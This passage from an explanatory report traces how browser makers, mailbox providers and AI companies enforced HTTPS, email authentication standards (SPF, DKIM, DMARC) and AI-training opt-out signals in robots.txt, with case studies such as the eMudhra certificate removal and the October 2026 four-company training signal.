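Browser makers then began reserving some features for secure pages. Service Workers, which let a site keep working when the user is offline, required HTTPS in both Chrome and Firefox. In April 2016 Chrome also stopped sharing users' locations with unencrypted pages. Each restriction had a security reason, since an attacker on the network could otherwise tamper with a page and use its access to these features. The restrictions also gave site owners a private benefit from HTTPS that had previously been missing. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth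 of HTTPS among top sites partly to site owners wanting to use such features.

Next, in early 2017, Firefox and Chrome started warning users against entering passwords or card numbers on HTTP pages, and in 2018 Chrome began labeling every HTTP page "Not secure" in the address bar. By then a site owner could remove the label for free, often in a few minutes. Let's Encrypt had left owners with so little reason not to adopt HTTPS that even a mild penalty could be enough to persuade them, by the same logic as the earlier example with two developers.

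The White House also required HTTPS on federal websites, and by January 2017 a clear majority of executive-branch domains supported it. 18F (2017), a digital services office inside the government, credited the policy with much of the change and found that government had overtaken the private sector. The order covered only the government's own sites, but it worked faster there than the browsers' incentives had elsewhere.

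### How far adoption went

HTTPS adoption rates differ considerably depending on whether one counts page loads or sites. In the table, a site offers HTTPS "by default" if it redirects HTTP visitors to HTTPS.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pages loaded over HTTPS in Chrome | 30–45% (2015) | 95–99% (about 2020) |
| 100 top non-Google sites, HTTPS by default | 24% (February 2016) | 44% (February 2017) |
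| Top million sites, HTTPS available | 30% (April 2016) | 40% (February 2017) |
| Top million sites, HTTPS by default | 5% (April 2016) | 10% (February 2017) |

The page-load figures come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), and the site counts come from Felt and colleagues. Large sites moved first. Mirian, Savage and Voelker noted in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018) that most visits were encrypted that year only because a minority of popular sites had switched. Felt and colleagues had predicted that smaller sites would need another five years unless a tool or a hosting service produced a breakthrough. Hosting services did help a great deal. By 2019 about 200 of them had built Let's Encrypt into their products, and some turned on HTTPS automatically for every customer.

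No study cited here separates the effects of free certificates, search ranking, restricted features and warnings, which overlapped in time. Felt and colleagues credit Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms for the growth among small sites, but this is their judgement, and they did not test it. Most of them worked for Google or Mozilla, and one, Barnes, had also helped build Let's Encrypt.

The share of encrypted page loads has hardly changed since 2020. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, for which certificates are hard to get. Excluding private addresses, Thompson and colleagues put the encrypted share at nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac.

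Because so little unencrypted traffic was left, Google decided that Chrome could interrupt it. In October 2025 it announced that a year later Chrome would ask users for permission before opening any public site without HTTPS. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that the warning was on by default for everyone. It explained that many users overlook the "Not secure" label, which appears only after the insecure connection has exposed their data. Users can still click through, and Chrome does not ask again about a site they visit at least every two weeks. Private addresses are exempt. According to *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026), nearly 95% of desktop users in the early rollout saw no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more.

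### Public logs and shorter certificates

Browser makers had to supervise the certificate authorities as well as the sites. This supervision is the part of HTTPS's history most like safety oversight, because in both cases a small number of companies do work that could harm everyone and that outsiders cannot easily observe.

Certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary consortium. Its Baseline Requirements specify, for example, how an authority may confirm that an applicant controls a domain. Unlike the IETF, the Forum decides by voting, but browser makers that lose a vote can still impose stricter rules themselves. In 2019 most of the authorities voted against a Google proposal to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 825 days to about 13 months. The next year Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates valid for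 more than 398 days, and the authorities complied because customers don't want certificates that fail on iPhones. In 2025 the Forum itself voted to reduce the limit in stages to 47 days by 2029. Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen key, but they would have been impractical when someone had to spend an hour on each renewal.

The other main reform, Certificate Transparency, was a response to break-ins at certificate authorities (Amann, Gasser and colleagues, *Mission Accomplished?*, 2017). In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued a false certificate for Google's domains. Under Certificate Transparency, an authority submits each certificate to public logs before issuing it. The logs are append-only, so nobody can quietly remove an entry. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate. Chrome has required these timestamps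 for all newly issued certificates since 2018. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

The IETF published Certificate Transparency in 2013 only as an experimental RFC, but authorities follow it because browsers reject their certificates if they don't.

### The removal of eMudhra

In October 2026 browser makers removed an Indian authority called eMudhra, and the case shows how the system deals with a failure.

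On Saturday 17 October, at 18:05 UTC, a security researcher reported to Google that eight of eMudhra's intermediate certificates had guessable private keys (*Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates*, 2026). In elliptic-curve cryptography, which eMudhra meant to use, a private key should be a very large random number. The public key is a fixed point on the curve "multiplied" by that number. Nobody has a practical way to recover a large random private key from the public key, but anyone can find a tiny one by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on until the result matches. One of eMudhra's private keys was the number 4 (Otto, *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*, 2026).

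The public keys were in published certificates, so anyone could check the researcher's claim by repeating the arithmetic in under a second. Anyone could also have used the private keys to forge a certificate for any website.

Google first sent Chrome a list of the eight keys to block, which took effect without a browser update or restart. Firefox, the Go programming language and the network company Cloudflare independently blocked the certificates too, according to MK in *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup*. Google then removed one of eMudhra's two root certificates from Chrome's list.

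Deciding what to do about the second root was harder because nobody had shown that any key under it was weak. Google, Mozilla and members of the public questioned eMudhra in Mozilla's public case file, *eMudhra* (2026). The company blamed a script error and said it had found no evidence of misuse, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). It also announced it would leave the global certificate business. EconoTimes's *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026) reports that eMudhra had first estimated that about 30,000 certificates would need replacing.

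In November, Google's Chrome Root Program (2026), the team in charge of the list, wrote in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the eight known keys. Chrome would therefore reject any certificate under the second root if its earliest log timestamp was later than 16 November. Older certificates would keep working, which spared eMudhra's customers a sudden failure. Chrome used the log timestamps because an authority can write a false date on its own certificate but cannot backdate a timestamp from somebody else's log.

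Google put the burden of proof on eMudhra, much as a safety regulator might with a manufacturer that would not answer questions after an accident. But Chrome had trusted the eight certificates until an outsider found the fault. The browser checks that a signature is valid, and a signature made with a guessed key passes that check. Chrome would still have required a log timestamp before accepting a forged certificate. Obtaining one would have left public evidence, but perhaps only after the harm was done.

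### Rule by a few browser makers

Critics can reasonably object that this is government by Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft. If any one of the larger browsers rejects a certificate authority, that authority's certificates lose most of their value, and it has no court to appeal to. Google also has conflicts of interest, because it issues certificates and sells advertising. HTTPS stops internet providers from profiling their customers by reading the pages they visit, but it does not stop Google from collecting data through its own code on those pages.

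A decision in December 2026 strengthens the objection. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Google gave certificate authorities just over three months' notice that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting those whose keys use P-256, a very common elliptic curve. About one in four unexpired certificates comes from such an authority, by Hurst's count, but nearly all of these will expire before the deadline, and most site owners will notice nothing. As Martin (2026) notes in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*, Google did not explain why it had singled out P-256. It cited only a call from the US National Security Agency to move more urgently to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The day before Google's announcement, US agencies had warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems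 in current use. Google may have had a good reason to say little, since the details of a flaw would help attackers, but the authorities still had to start replacing their keys without knowing why.

Defenders of the system reply that public specifications and logs limit what a browser maker can do. This reply is strong in eMudhra's case, because Google could not have invented the weak keys, the questioning took place on a public site, and rival browser makers reached similar conclusions from the same evidence. If Google had been lenient with its own certificate business, outsiders could have pointed to the logs.

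The reply works less well for policy changes, such as a new limit on lifetimes or the rejection of P-256. People can use logs to check what an authority did, but not to judge whether a new rule is wise or its deadline fair. The main restraint on such changes is browser makers' need to keep their users. If a browser warned about half the web, people would learn to ignore its warnings or switch to another browser, which is presumably why Google waited until more than 95% of page loads were encrypted before making Chrome's warning the default. This restraint protects popular sites much better than it protects a small certificate authority.

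### Checking every connection

Browser makers could enforce HTTPS because software can check compliance on each connection. In a fraction of a second, the browser confirms that the certificate covers the right domain and has not expired, that its signatures lead to a trusted root, and that the server holds the matching private key. A site can't pass these checks with a made-up string, as it could with Internet Explorer's P3P check by sending "HONK". The penalty is also nearly certain, because Chrome can detect a bad certificate at every visit, whereas California has to find companies that ignore an opt-out signal one at a time.

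Certificate authorities also sold "extended validation" certificates, for which their staff examined documents to confirm which company was behind a site. Browsers displayed these sites differently, but research found that users did not notice or understand the distinction, and by 2019 Chrome, Firefox and Safari had dropped the special display or were about to. Aas and colleagues never offered such certificates, because the checks could not be fully automated and the benefit was unclear. Sites can still buy extended validation certificates, but browsers require only proof that a site's owner controls the domain.

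## Email authentication: standards enforced by the large mailbox providers

Anyone can put any address in the "From" line of an email. SMTP, the protocol that carries mail between servers, dates from 1982, and its designers gave it no way to verify a sender. A criminal can therefore send a message that appears to come from the recipient's bank, which is known as spoofing. Engineers developed three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, to prevent this, but for years most domain owners did not use all three. Then Google, Yahoo and Microsoft began to penalise large senders that lacked them, much as browser makers had penalised sites without HTTPS.

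### One message through three checks

Suppose a bank that owns the domain bank.example emails a statement to a customer. The message carries two sender addresses. One is the return address, which servers use to report failed deliveries and which the customer rarely sees. The other is the "From" address at the top of the message.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF), introduced in 2003, checks an email's return address. A bank, for example, uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains, to publish a list of the machines that may send its mail. When a machine tries to deliver a bank statement to a customer, the customer's mailbox provider looks up the list for the domain in the return address and checks whether the machine is on it.

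Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the bank's server signs the message with a private key and names bank.example as the signer. The provider fetches the matching public key from DNS and verifies the signature, which also shows that nobody has altered the signed parts of the message.

Neither check involves the "From" address. A scammer who owns scam.example can publish an SPF list for that domain, sign messages with its key and pass both checks, even if the "From" line names the bank. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes this gap by having the provider check whether a domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line. One match is enough, and by default news.bank.example counts as a match for bank.example.

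| Check | The bank's statement | A forgery sent from scam.example |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Passes for bank.example | Passes for scam.example |
| DKIM | Passes for bank.example | Passes for scam.example |
| DMARC, with bank.example in the "From" line | Passes | Fails |

The bank also publishes a DMARC record in DNS, with a policy for messages that fail authentication. "None" expresses no preference. "Quarantine" means that the provider should treat the message as suspicious, usually by putting it in the spam folder, and "reject" means that it should refuse the message. The policy is only a request, and the current specification, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), leaves the final decision to the provider. The record can also include an address for reports, which show the bank who is sending mail in its name.

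### Slow growth before 2024

*Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2025) compares its own survey of the million most popular domains with earlier ones. About 37% of domains had an SPF record in 2014 and 60% in May 2023. DMARC adoption rose from 0.5% in 2014 to 5.1% in 2018 and 22.6% in May 2023.

Many of the SPF records offered little protection. In a larger sample of 12 million domains, about a third of those with SPF let more than 100,000 IP addresses send mail in their name, mostly because they had included the entire address range of a big hosting or email company. Thirty-nine domains explicitly authorised every IPv4 address.

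DMARC benefits the domain owners who adopt it, whereas sites gained nothing by honouring Do Not Track. It makes an owner's name harder to forge, which matters much more to a bank than to a small shop. But a strict policy can also block the owner's real mail if someone has forgotten about, for example, an old server or an outside newsletter service. Herr and Levine therefore describe starting with a policy of "none" and studying the reports, possibly for many months, before asking providers to block anything.

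In 2017 the US government ordered civilian federal agencies to adopt all three standards and move to "reject" within a year. Their DMARC adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a comparison of national email rules. As with HTTPS, the government was ordering its own agencies to act, which is easier than persuading millions of unrelated domain owners.

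### The bulk-sender rules

On 3 October 2023 Google announced requirements for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). These bulk senders had until February 2024 to authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe from commercial messages with one click and keep spam complaints below a set rate. Yahoo supported the changes and began enforcing its own version in February 2024, but it declines to say how many messages make someone a bulk sender.

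Google first returned temporary errors for a small portion of non-compliant messages, then began rejecting messages in April 2024, according to TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam*. It stepped up enforcement in November 2025. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* states that the 5,000-message threshold includes messages from subdomains, and that a domain that reaches it once is permanently classified as a bulk sender.

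Gmail's penalties depend on which requirement a bulk sender fails. Gmail may reject messages or put them in spam if they fail SPF or DKIM, or if neither matches the "From" domain. For a missing DMARC record, the table of penalties in Google's FAQ lists only the loss of help with delivery problems, although the FAQ also includes an error code for slowing down mail from domains without one. A DMARC policy of "none" satisfies the requirement.

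Microsoft followed with a rule for its consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail. *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025) announced the rule on 2 April 2025. According to Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, it took effect on 5 May for domains sending more than 5,000 messages a day. Microsoft had planned to send failing messages to the junk folder first, but on 29 April it changed the penalty to rejection, partly to avoid confusion about why a message was in junk (quoted in Windows Report, *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*).

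Microsoft also accepts a DMARC policy of "none". When a reader asked in the comments on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* why it did not demand more, the company replied that it wanted to move towards stricter authentication without major disruption. It left business mailboxes out of the rule because their complex mail flows "can break DMARC".

### More records, but less enforcement

According to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Google reported 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024. If both figures cover the same period, roughly 140 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived. Google had already reported a 75% fall after it began requiring some form of authentication from all senders in 2022. Only Google can count Gmail's messages, so outsiders cannot check these figures. The figures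 also don't measure how much fraud stopped, because plenty of unauthenticated mail comes from honest senders with badly configured servers.

DMARC records are public, so outsiders can count them. According to DMARC Report, the vendor EasyDMARC found valid records on 523,921 of 1.8 million popular domains in 2023 (29%), 858,782 in 2025 (48%) and 937,931 in early 2026 (52%). *DMARC policy growth 2020 through 2025* (2026) explains that counts across the whole internet are less reliable because operators sometimes publish millions of records, most of which disappear within a few quarters.

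Berezin, in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, used daily DNS snapshots from a Dutch research project. In July 2026, 458,467 of the top million domains published DMARC records, about twice the share that Czybik and colleagues had found three years earlier. Some of that growth would probably have happened without the 2024 rules, since adoption was already rising quickly before Google announced them, but Berezin also sees a distinct jump when they arrived.

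Only 46.9% of those domains fully applied "quarantine" or "reject". The most common record, identical across 58,064 domains, contained only a version number and a policy of "none", with no address for reports. Berezin says such a record "protects nobody". It resembles the meaningless P3P codes that sites sent to satisfy Internet Explorer, but these records are truthful and the mailbox providers have openly agreed to accept them.

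A second survey found more favourable results. Chenard, in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, reports that 58.1% of the most popular domains published DMARC in August 2026, and that 64.0% of those had an enforcing policy. Chenard runs a company that works on email authentication, but the difference from Berezin's result need not reflect bias, because the sample covers only the top 100,000 domains, whose owners are likely to have more technical staff. Even in this sample, the owners of only about 37% of domains asked providers to act against forgeries.

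The 2024 rules may have reduced spoofing even though the enforcement rate is low. They require a bulk sender's own messages to pass authentication, so providers can be more suspicious of messages that fail. But the rules give domain owners little reason to ask every provider to block forgeries.

### Mailing lists and small senders

A strict DMARC policy can block legitimate mail as well as forgeries. Suppose Bob, whose employer has a policy of "reject", writes to a mailing list. The list's server forwards his message to the subscribers, but that server is not on his employer's SPF list. If the list has also added a footer, the DKIM signature no longer matches the text, so the message fails DMARC and some subscribers' providers refuse it. The list software may then treat those subscribers' addresses as invalid and unsubscribe them.

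List operators avoid this by replacing Bob's "From" address with the list's address or an altered version of his own. Herr and Levine call these workarounds "far from ideal" but firmly established. Engineers have looked for a better solution for a decade, but none has become widely used. Google exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from its requirement that domains match, but the exemption does not override a strict policy that the author's employer has published.

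Senders below the 5,000-message threshold are exempt from the formal rules but can still have trouble getting mail delivered. Sean Kamath, who runs two servers for family members, complained in a comment on Berezin's article that Google usually marked their mail as spam, and feared that a stricter DMARC policy would make things worse. Hager and Petrlic (2026) found that providers sometimes refuse even correctly authenticated messages because of DNS failures.

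These difficulties give people a reason to move their mail to a large company. By Berezin's count, the share of popular mail-receiving domains that run their own servers fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026, while Google and Microsoft together handled 38.6%. The decline increases the two companies' power to set rules such as those for bulk senders, but it began long before those rules, so they cannot be its main cause.

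### A standard that arrived after its enforcement

The first DMARC specification, published in 2015, was an RFC but not an IETF standard. According to The Rejected Folder's *RFC 9989, 9990, 9991 (May 2026) explained*, it came through the Independent Submission Stream, which publishes RFCs without the IETF's endorsement. An IETF working group then spent more than seven years revising it. Google and Yahoo started enforcing their email authentication rules more than two years before the group finished.

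The revised DMARC specification, RFC 9989, became a Proposed Standard in May 2026 and replaced the 2015 document. Existing records continue to work. The working group had discussed dropping SPF from DMARC because overly broad SPF lists let strangers pass as the domain owner. It could not reach consensus, so SPF remained part of the standard.

The mailbox providers, not the working group, set the 5,000-message threshold, the complaint limit and the deadlines. One advantage is that providers can see attacks as they happen and respond much faster than a group that takes seven years to revise a document. But senders had little say. Microsoft gave them about a month's notice and changed the penalty six days before the rule took effect.

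The new standard also forbids mailbox providers from rejecting a message solely because the domain's policy is "reject". Without other evidence, they must treat the message as suspicious instead. This would protect many mailing-list messages, but Herr and Levine acknowledge that few providers take such precautions and that "it is unlikely that any advice in this document will change that". Providers can refuse mail from senders who ignore the standard, but nobody has similar power over providers.

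### A verified sender can still be dishonest

A DMARC pass means that the owner of the domain in the "From" line authorised its use. Herr and Levine specify that a pass carries no judgement about the message or the owner. A scammer can register a domain that looks like the bank's, set up all three standards correctly and pass every check. The scammer can also put the bank's name in the display name, which DMARC does not check and which many mail programs show more prominently than the address.

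*Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) examined mail sent to organisations in 2020 and 2021. About 10% of phishing messages passed DMARC, while fewer than half of legitimate ones did, and authentication results were the least useful information for telling the two apart. A failure is probably a stronger warning now that more honest senders authenticate their mail, but a pass may have gained less value because the bulk-sender rules also give scammers a reason to authenticate their domains.

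Providers therefore judge a sender's conduct separately from authentication. Google tells bulk senders to keep user complaints below 0.1% of messages and never to reach 0.3%, and it also filters messages by their content. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, said that Gmail users had reported 35% fewer scams than in the previous holiday season and credited new security features, including a language model trained on phishing and spam. Authentication lets providers attribute complaints to the right domain, so that a forger's spam does not damage the reputation of the domain it imitates.

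Signatures could similarly show which company operates an AI agent or web crawler, or confirm that a developer published a particular safety claim. Someone would still have to find out whether the agent behaves well or the claim is true. Mailbox providers get much of their evidence from recipients, who can read a message and report it as spam within seconds. But a person using an AI agent may never see it do something unsafe, and so would have nothing to report.

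## AI training opt-outs: robots.txt, the IETF working group and the four-company signal

A crawler, a program that collects web pages, may identify itself honestly and still collect pages for a purpose their owner dislikes. Many publishers want search engines to list their articles but do not want AI companies to train models on them. They rely mostly on robots.txt, a file in which a site asks crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages. An IETF working group has spent nearly two years designing a way for sites to state how AI companies may use a page after collecting it. On 30 October 2026, before the group had finished, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a signal that an Anthropic engineer had submitted that day.

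### What robots.txt can express

Sites have used robots.txt since the 1990s, and the IETF published the format as RFC 9309, the Robots Exclusion Protocol, in September 2022. A crawler should read the file before it requests anything else from a site. A short one might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data. The group of lines under its name is a request to fetch nothing, since every path on a site begins with "/". Any crawler without its own group should follow the group marked with an asterisk, which allows it to fetch everything outside the drafts folder. The file can't block a crawler that ignores it.

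Robots.txt rules cover only fetching. After a crawler collects a recipe, its operator could list it in search results, train a model on it, or supply it to a chatbot that is answering a question, which the industry calls grounding. The site may receive the same request in all three cases, and a rule about fetching cannot allow one use and refuse another. Google's Gary Illyes acknowledged in October 2026 that robots.txt covers crawling and not AI training (Southern, 2026, *Google's Illyes*).

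AI companies have worked around this by using several names. OpenAI collects pages for ChatGPT's search under the name OAI-SearchBot, so the file above keeps a site out of OpenAI's training data but not out of ChatGPT's search results, as the Japanese guide AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026) explains. Google created a name, "Google-Extended", that has no crawler of its own. A site that disallows it tells Google not to train Gemini models on the pages its ordinary crawlers collect, or use those pages to ground answers in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI, Google's service for developers (Rijo, *Explaining Google-Extended*, 2026). The workaround helps only with companies that offer such names, and the site's owner has to keep track of them all.

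### What server logs can show

In 30 days, crawlers from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties tracked by the firm ScalePost, and only 0.15% of the requests were for robots.txt (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). A crawler does not need the file very often, because RFC 9309 lets it reuse a copy for a day, in which time it may request thousands of pages. The 0.15% amounts to about 1.5 million requests in the month, or about 250 a day from each company to each property if they were spread evenly over four companies and 50 properties. Some properties probably contain several sites, each with its own file, and an average can hide a crawler that never requests robots.txt. Even so, the figure gives no reason to think that these companies seldom check the file.

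It also does not show whether they obey. Checking that requires comparing the pages a crawler fetched with the rules in force at the time. A site can do this from its own logs if the crawler identifies itself accurately, but it will miss crawlers disguised as a person's browser.

Compliance with a rule about use is even harder to check. A company that honours a training opt-out may still fetch the page, for search or another purpose, and then leave it out of the training data. The site's operator can't distinguish its request from that of a company that ignores the opt-out, because the difference arises later on a private server, as it did with P3P and opt-out signals.

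### The AI Preferences working group

The IETF formed its AI Preferences group, AIPREF, in early 2025. That February, *Short Usage Strings for AI* (Thomson, 2025) already separated the acquisition of content from its use. Its proposed signals covered only use, including model training and what people do with the models afterwards.

The group has since adopted two drafts. One defines terms for different uses of a site's content. The other, the IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), specifies how a site states its preferences about those uses, either in robots.txt or in the headers that a server sends with each page. For example, a site could add the line "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" to refuse AI training while still letting every crawler access its pages.

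Most of the argument has been over the vocabulary. In mid-2025 the IETF group's draft had five categories: text and data mining, AI training, generative AI training, search and AI inference. By August 2026, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) retained only two.

Keller and Thomson define AI model training as using content to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. This covers training a chatbot or an image generator but not, for example, a spam filter. It also excludes grounding, in which a chatbot reads a page while answering a question, because that doesn't require changing the model's parameters.

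The other is search, which means selecting pages and directing users to them. The results must link to the original, and any excerpt must help the user judge whether the page is relevant. AI-written summaries do not count as search. A search company may train models on the pages only if it uses those models and their output solely for search in this sense.

A site can allow or disallow each use. If it does neither, its preference is "unknown", and the group takes no position on what a company should then do. When two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies, although a contract can override both. Keller and Thomson do not require anyone to follow a preference and note that preferences "are not a security mechanism".

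The August draft opens with a warning that none of it reflects consensus, but *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) describes more progress. Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, reports that after the group met in person at the end of August, it was close to settling the definition of training. The discussion of search was more heated, but the group provisionally agreed on most of that definition too. The use of content when an AI system answers a question, which participants have variously called inference, grounding and "AI use", remains contentious.

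The IETF's *AI Preferences* (2025) attempted a definition that covered any use of content as input to a trained model. Read literally, that includes a chatbot that answers from a newspaper's article so fully that nobody visits the newspaper, but also a translation tool, a program that describes pictures to a blind reader, and the ranking model inside an ordinary search engine. A narrower definition has to separate answers that replace a visit from tools that help someone read the page, and much of the money at stake depends on where that line falls. As with the definition of "tracking" in the Do Not Track group, a chair cannot settle this on technical grounds.

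The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the IETF working group's direction. Noble (2026), in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, defends automated access to public information as a central benefit of an open internet. People use crawlers to find and preserve information, report news and discover security flaws. A refusal limited to generative AI training would not affect most of those activities if everyone read it as written. The EFF's objection is stronger if the refusal covers a broad category such as "AI use", or if site owners who distrust voluntary signals block crawlers entirely. Keller and Thomson address part of the objection by specifying that a preference does not affect exceptions in copyright law.

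### The signal of 30 October

On 30 October, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic told the group's mailing list that he had submitted a new Internet-Draft. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would support it (Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*).

Instead of adding a new kind of line to robots.txt, Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, uses the existing lines under an invented name, much as Google had done with Google-Extended. A newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of training data, but is happy for companies to train on its press releases, would write:

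```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

No crawler has that name, but a participating company looks it up in the file as if one did and treats the result as the site's preference on training. Both rules match a page at /press/merger.html, and RFC 9309 gives priority to the longer one, so the company may train on that page. Only the "Disallow" line matches an article at /news/merger.html, so the company treats the article as opted out of training, though its crawlers may still fetch it unless another group in the file forbids that.

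The asterisk group does not apply to the invented name. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a robots.txt file that disallows everything to every crawler therefore expresses no training preference, and that no robots.txt file in existence when Kelley wrote the draft expressed one either.

Kelley's design has a technical advantage over the working group's. Google's software for reading robots.txt discards any line it does not recognise, so it would ignore "Content-Usage" until Google changed it. Many crawlers already in use could read Kelley's version with much less work, because they can already look up a name. Site owners could write one group of three lines instead of maintaining a growing list of crawlers.

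The four companies have agreed on the line but not on all its effects. This is what each had announced by early November:

| Company | Start | What the shared opt-out does |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Refuses training only. A separate setting on each page covers grounding. |
| Google | Early 2027 | Refuses Gemini training and also grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI, unless the site has a separate rule for Google-Extended. |
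| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Refuses training. Existing rules for its crawlers still apply. |
| Anthropic | Work under way, no date | No details beyond the draft. |

Google's version goes beyond what the site has asked for. A newspaper that refuses training also disappears from the cited sources in Gemini's answers, although grounding is not training under the group's definition. It can become eligible for those answers again by explicitly allowing Google-Extended (Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*), but this also allows Google to train on its articles, because Google-Extended controls both uses. Neither choice affects its place in Google Search, and the AI-written summaries there have a separate opt-out.

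Microsoft treats training and grounding separately. Many site owners use two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, to limit what its AI products do with a page, but Microsoft will stop treating those tags as AI preferences on 1 March 2027. According to Sasson, it will also disregard them across a whole site as soon as it detects either of the new preferences there. A publisher that adds the shared line to refuse training could therefore open its pages to grounding, which Microsoft allows by default.

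OpenAI has not explained which rule applies if a site refuses training through the shared line but allows GPTBot. These differences are small compared with those over Do Not Track, but a publisher still has to study each company's rules to know what it has refused.

### What the companies left out

Cooper's main criticism concerns search. Google and Microsoft, which together run almost the entire web search market, could have offered sites a simple way to declare "search: yes; AI training: no", and Cooper finds it notable that they did not. The working group already had a mostly agreed definition of search that they could have used. Under that definition, permission to use a page for search does not extend to summarising it, so the declaration would have affected both companies, which now put AI-written answers in their search products.

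The draft does not cover the use of content when an AI system answers a question either, although Cooper observes that the industry's attention has moved to such uses. Content Signals, a rival robots.txt format, has separate settings for search, AI input and AI training on one line. specification.website's *Content Signals in robots.txt* notes that AI providers have not yet announced support for any shared mechanism that offers all three settings.

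Publishers' representatives were lukewarm. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents online publishers, called the signal "window dressing" because the four companies had not promised to stop buying material from other firms' crawlers or using Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. This gap is serious because Kelley's signal applies only to a path on one site, so a copy of the same article elsewhere does not carry it. Bannister still thought the signal was worth having as one more tool.

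Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that works on publishers' standards, objected that the draft permits training unless a site opts out. Springer is right about the effect, although a silent site has formally stated no preference. A company that already trains on public pages will presumably keep using any site that doesn't object.

OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary and encourages other providers to join. OpenAI published a separate post, *Fair use benefits everyone*, the same day. Meta had not committed to the signal by 10 November, though a spokesperson said that the company strongly supported publishers' ability to express preferences. Meta's absence matters because a company that honours opt-outs loses training data that its rivals keep, much as a site that honoured Do Not Track lost advertising income. By moving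 together, the four companies avoid falling behind one another, but they can still fall behind Meta and developers that have made no commitment.

### The EU Code of Practice

In the European Union, ignoring an opt-out can have legal consequences. EU copyright law generally lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rights holder has objected. For online material, the objection can be a machine-readable signal. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such objections. Developers can show compliance by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which also has a chapter on safety. Most of the largest American and European developers have signed, and signatories commit to follow the machine-readable preferences that sites express.

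Cooper reports that the drafting of the Code helped lead the IETF to start AIPREF. Google cites the Code in support of the new signal because the Code recognises robots.txt as a primary way for publishers to express their preferences. The Code therefore gave the companies a reason to want a clear format, apart from goodwill or market pull. A promise to follow machine-readable preferences is open-ended if anyone can invent a format, but much easier to manage if most sites use the same one.

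The commitment also makes the four announcements harder to retract. Keller and Thomson note that a recipient can only apply a preference it understands. A signatory that has publicly said it can read a signal will struggle to claim in Europe that it doesn't understand it.

But the Code's commitment covers only the companies that have signed it, so it protects publishers less than California's privacy law protects people who send Global Privacy Control signals. Under both, someone has to find out what a company did with the data.

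### Verifying crawlers with Web Bot Auth

A site that doubts a company's promises can block its crawler entirely. Unlike a use preference, blocking does not depend on trusting the company, but the site must be able to identify the crawler. Crawlers usually identify themselves with a line of text that anyone can copy, so any crawler can pose as GPTBot. Some sites therefore keep lists of the internet addresses that real crawlers use.

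The IETF formed a second group, Web Bot Auth, on 23 October 2025 to replace these methods with cryptography (IESG's *WG Action* (2025)). As with DKIM for email, a site would check a crawler's signature against its operator's published public key. The charter covers search crawlers, web archives, AI training crawlers and agents that visit sites for a user. It set an April 2026 target for sending the main specifications to the IESG.

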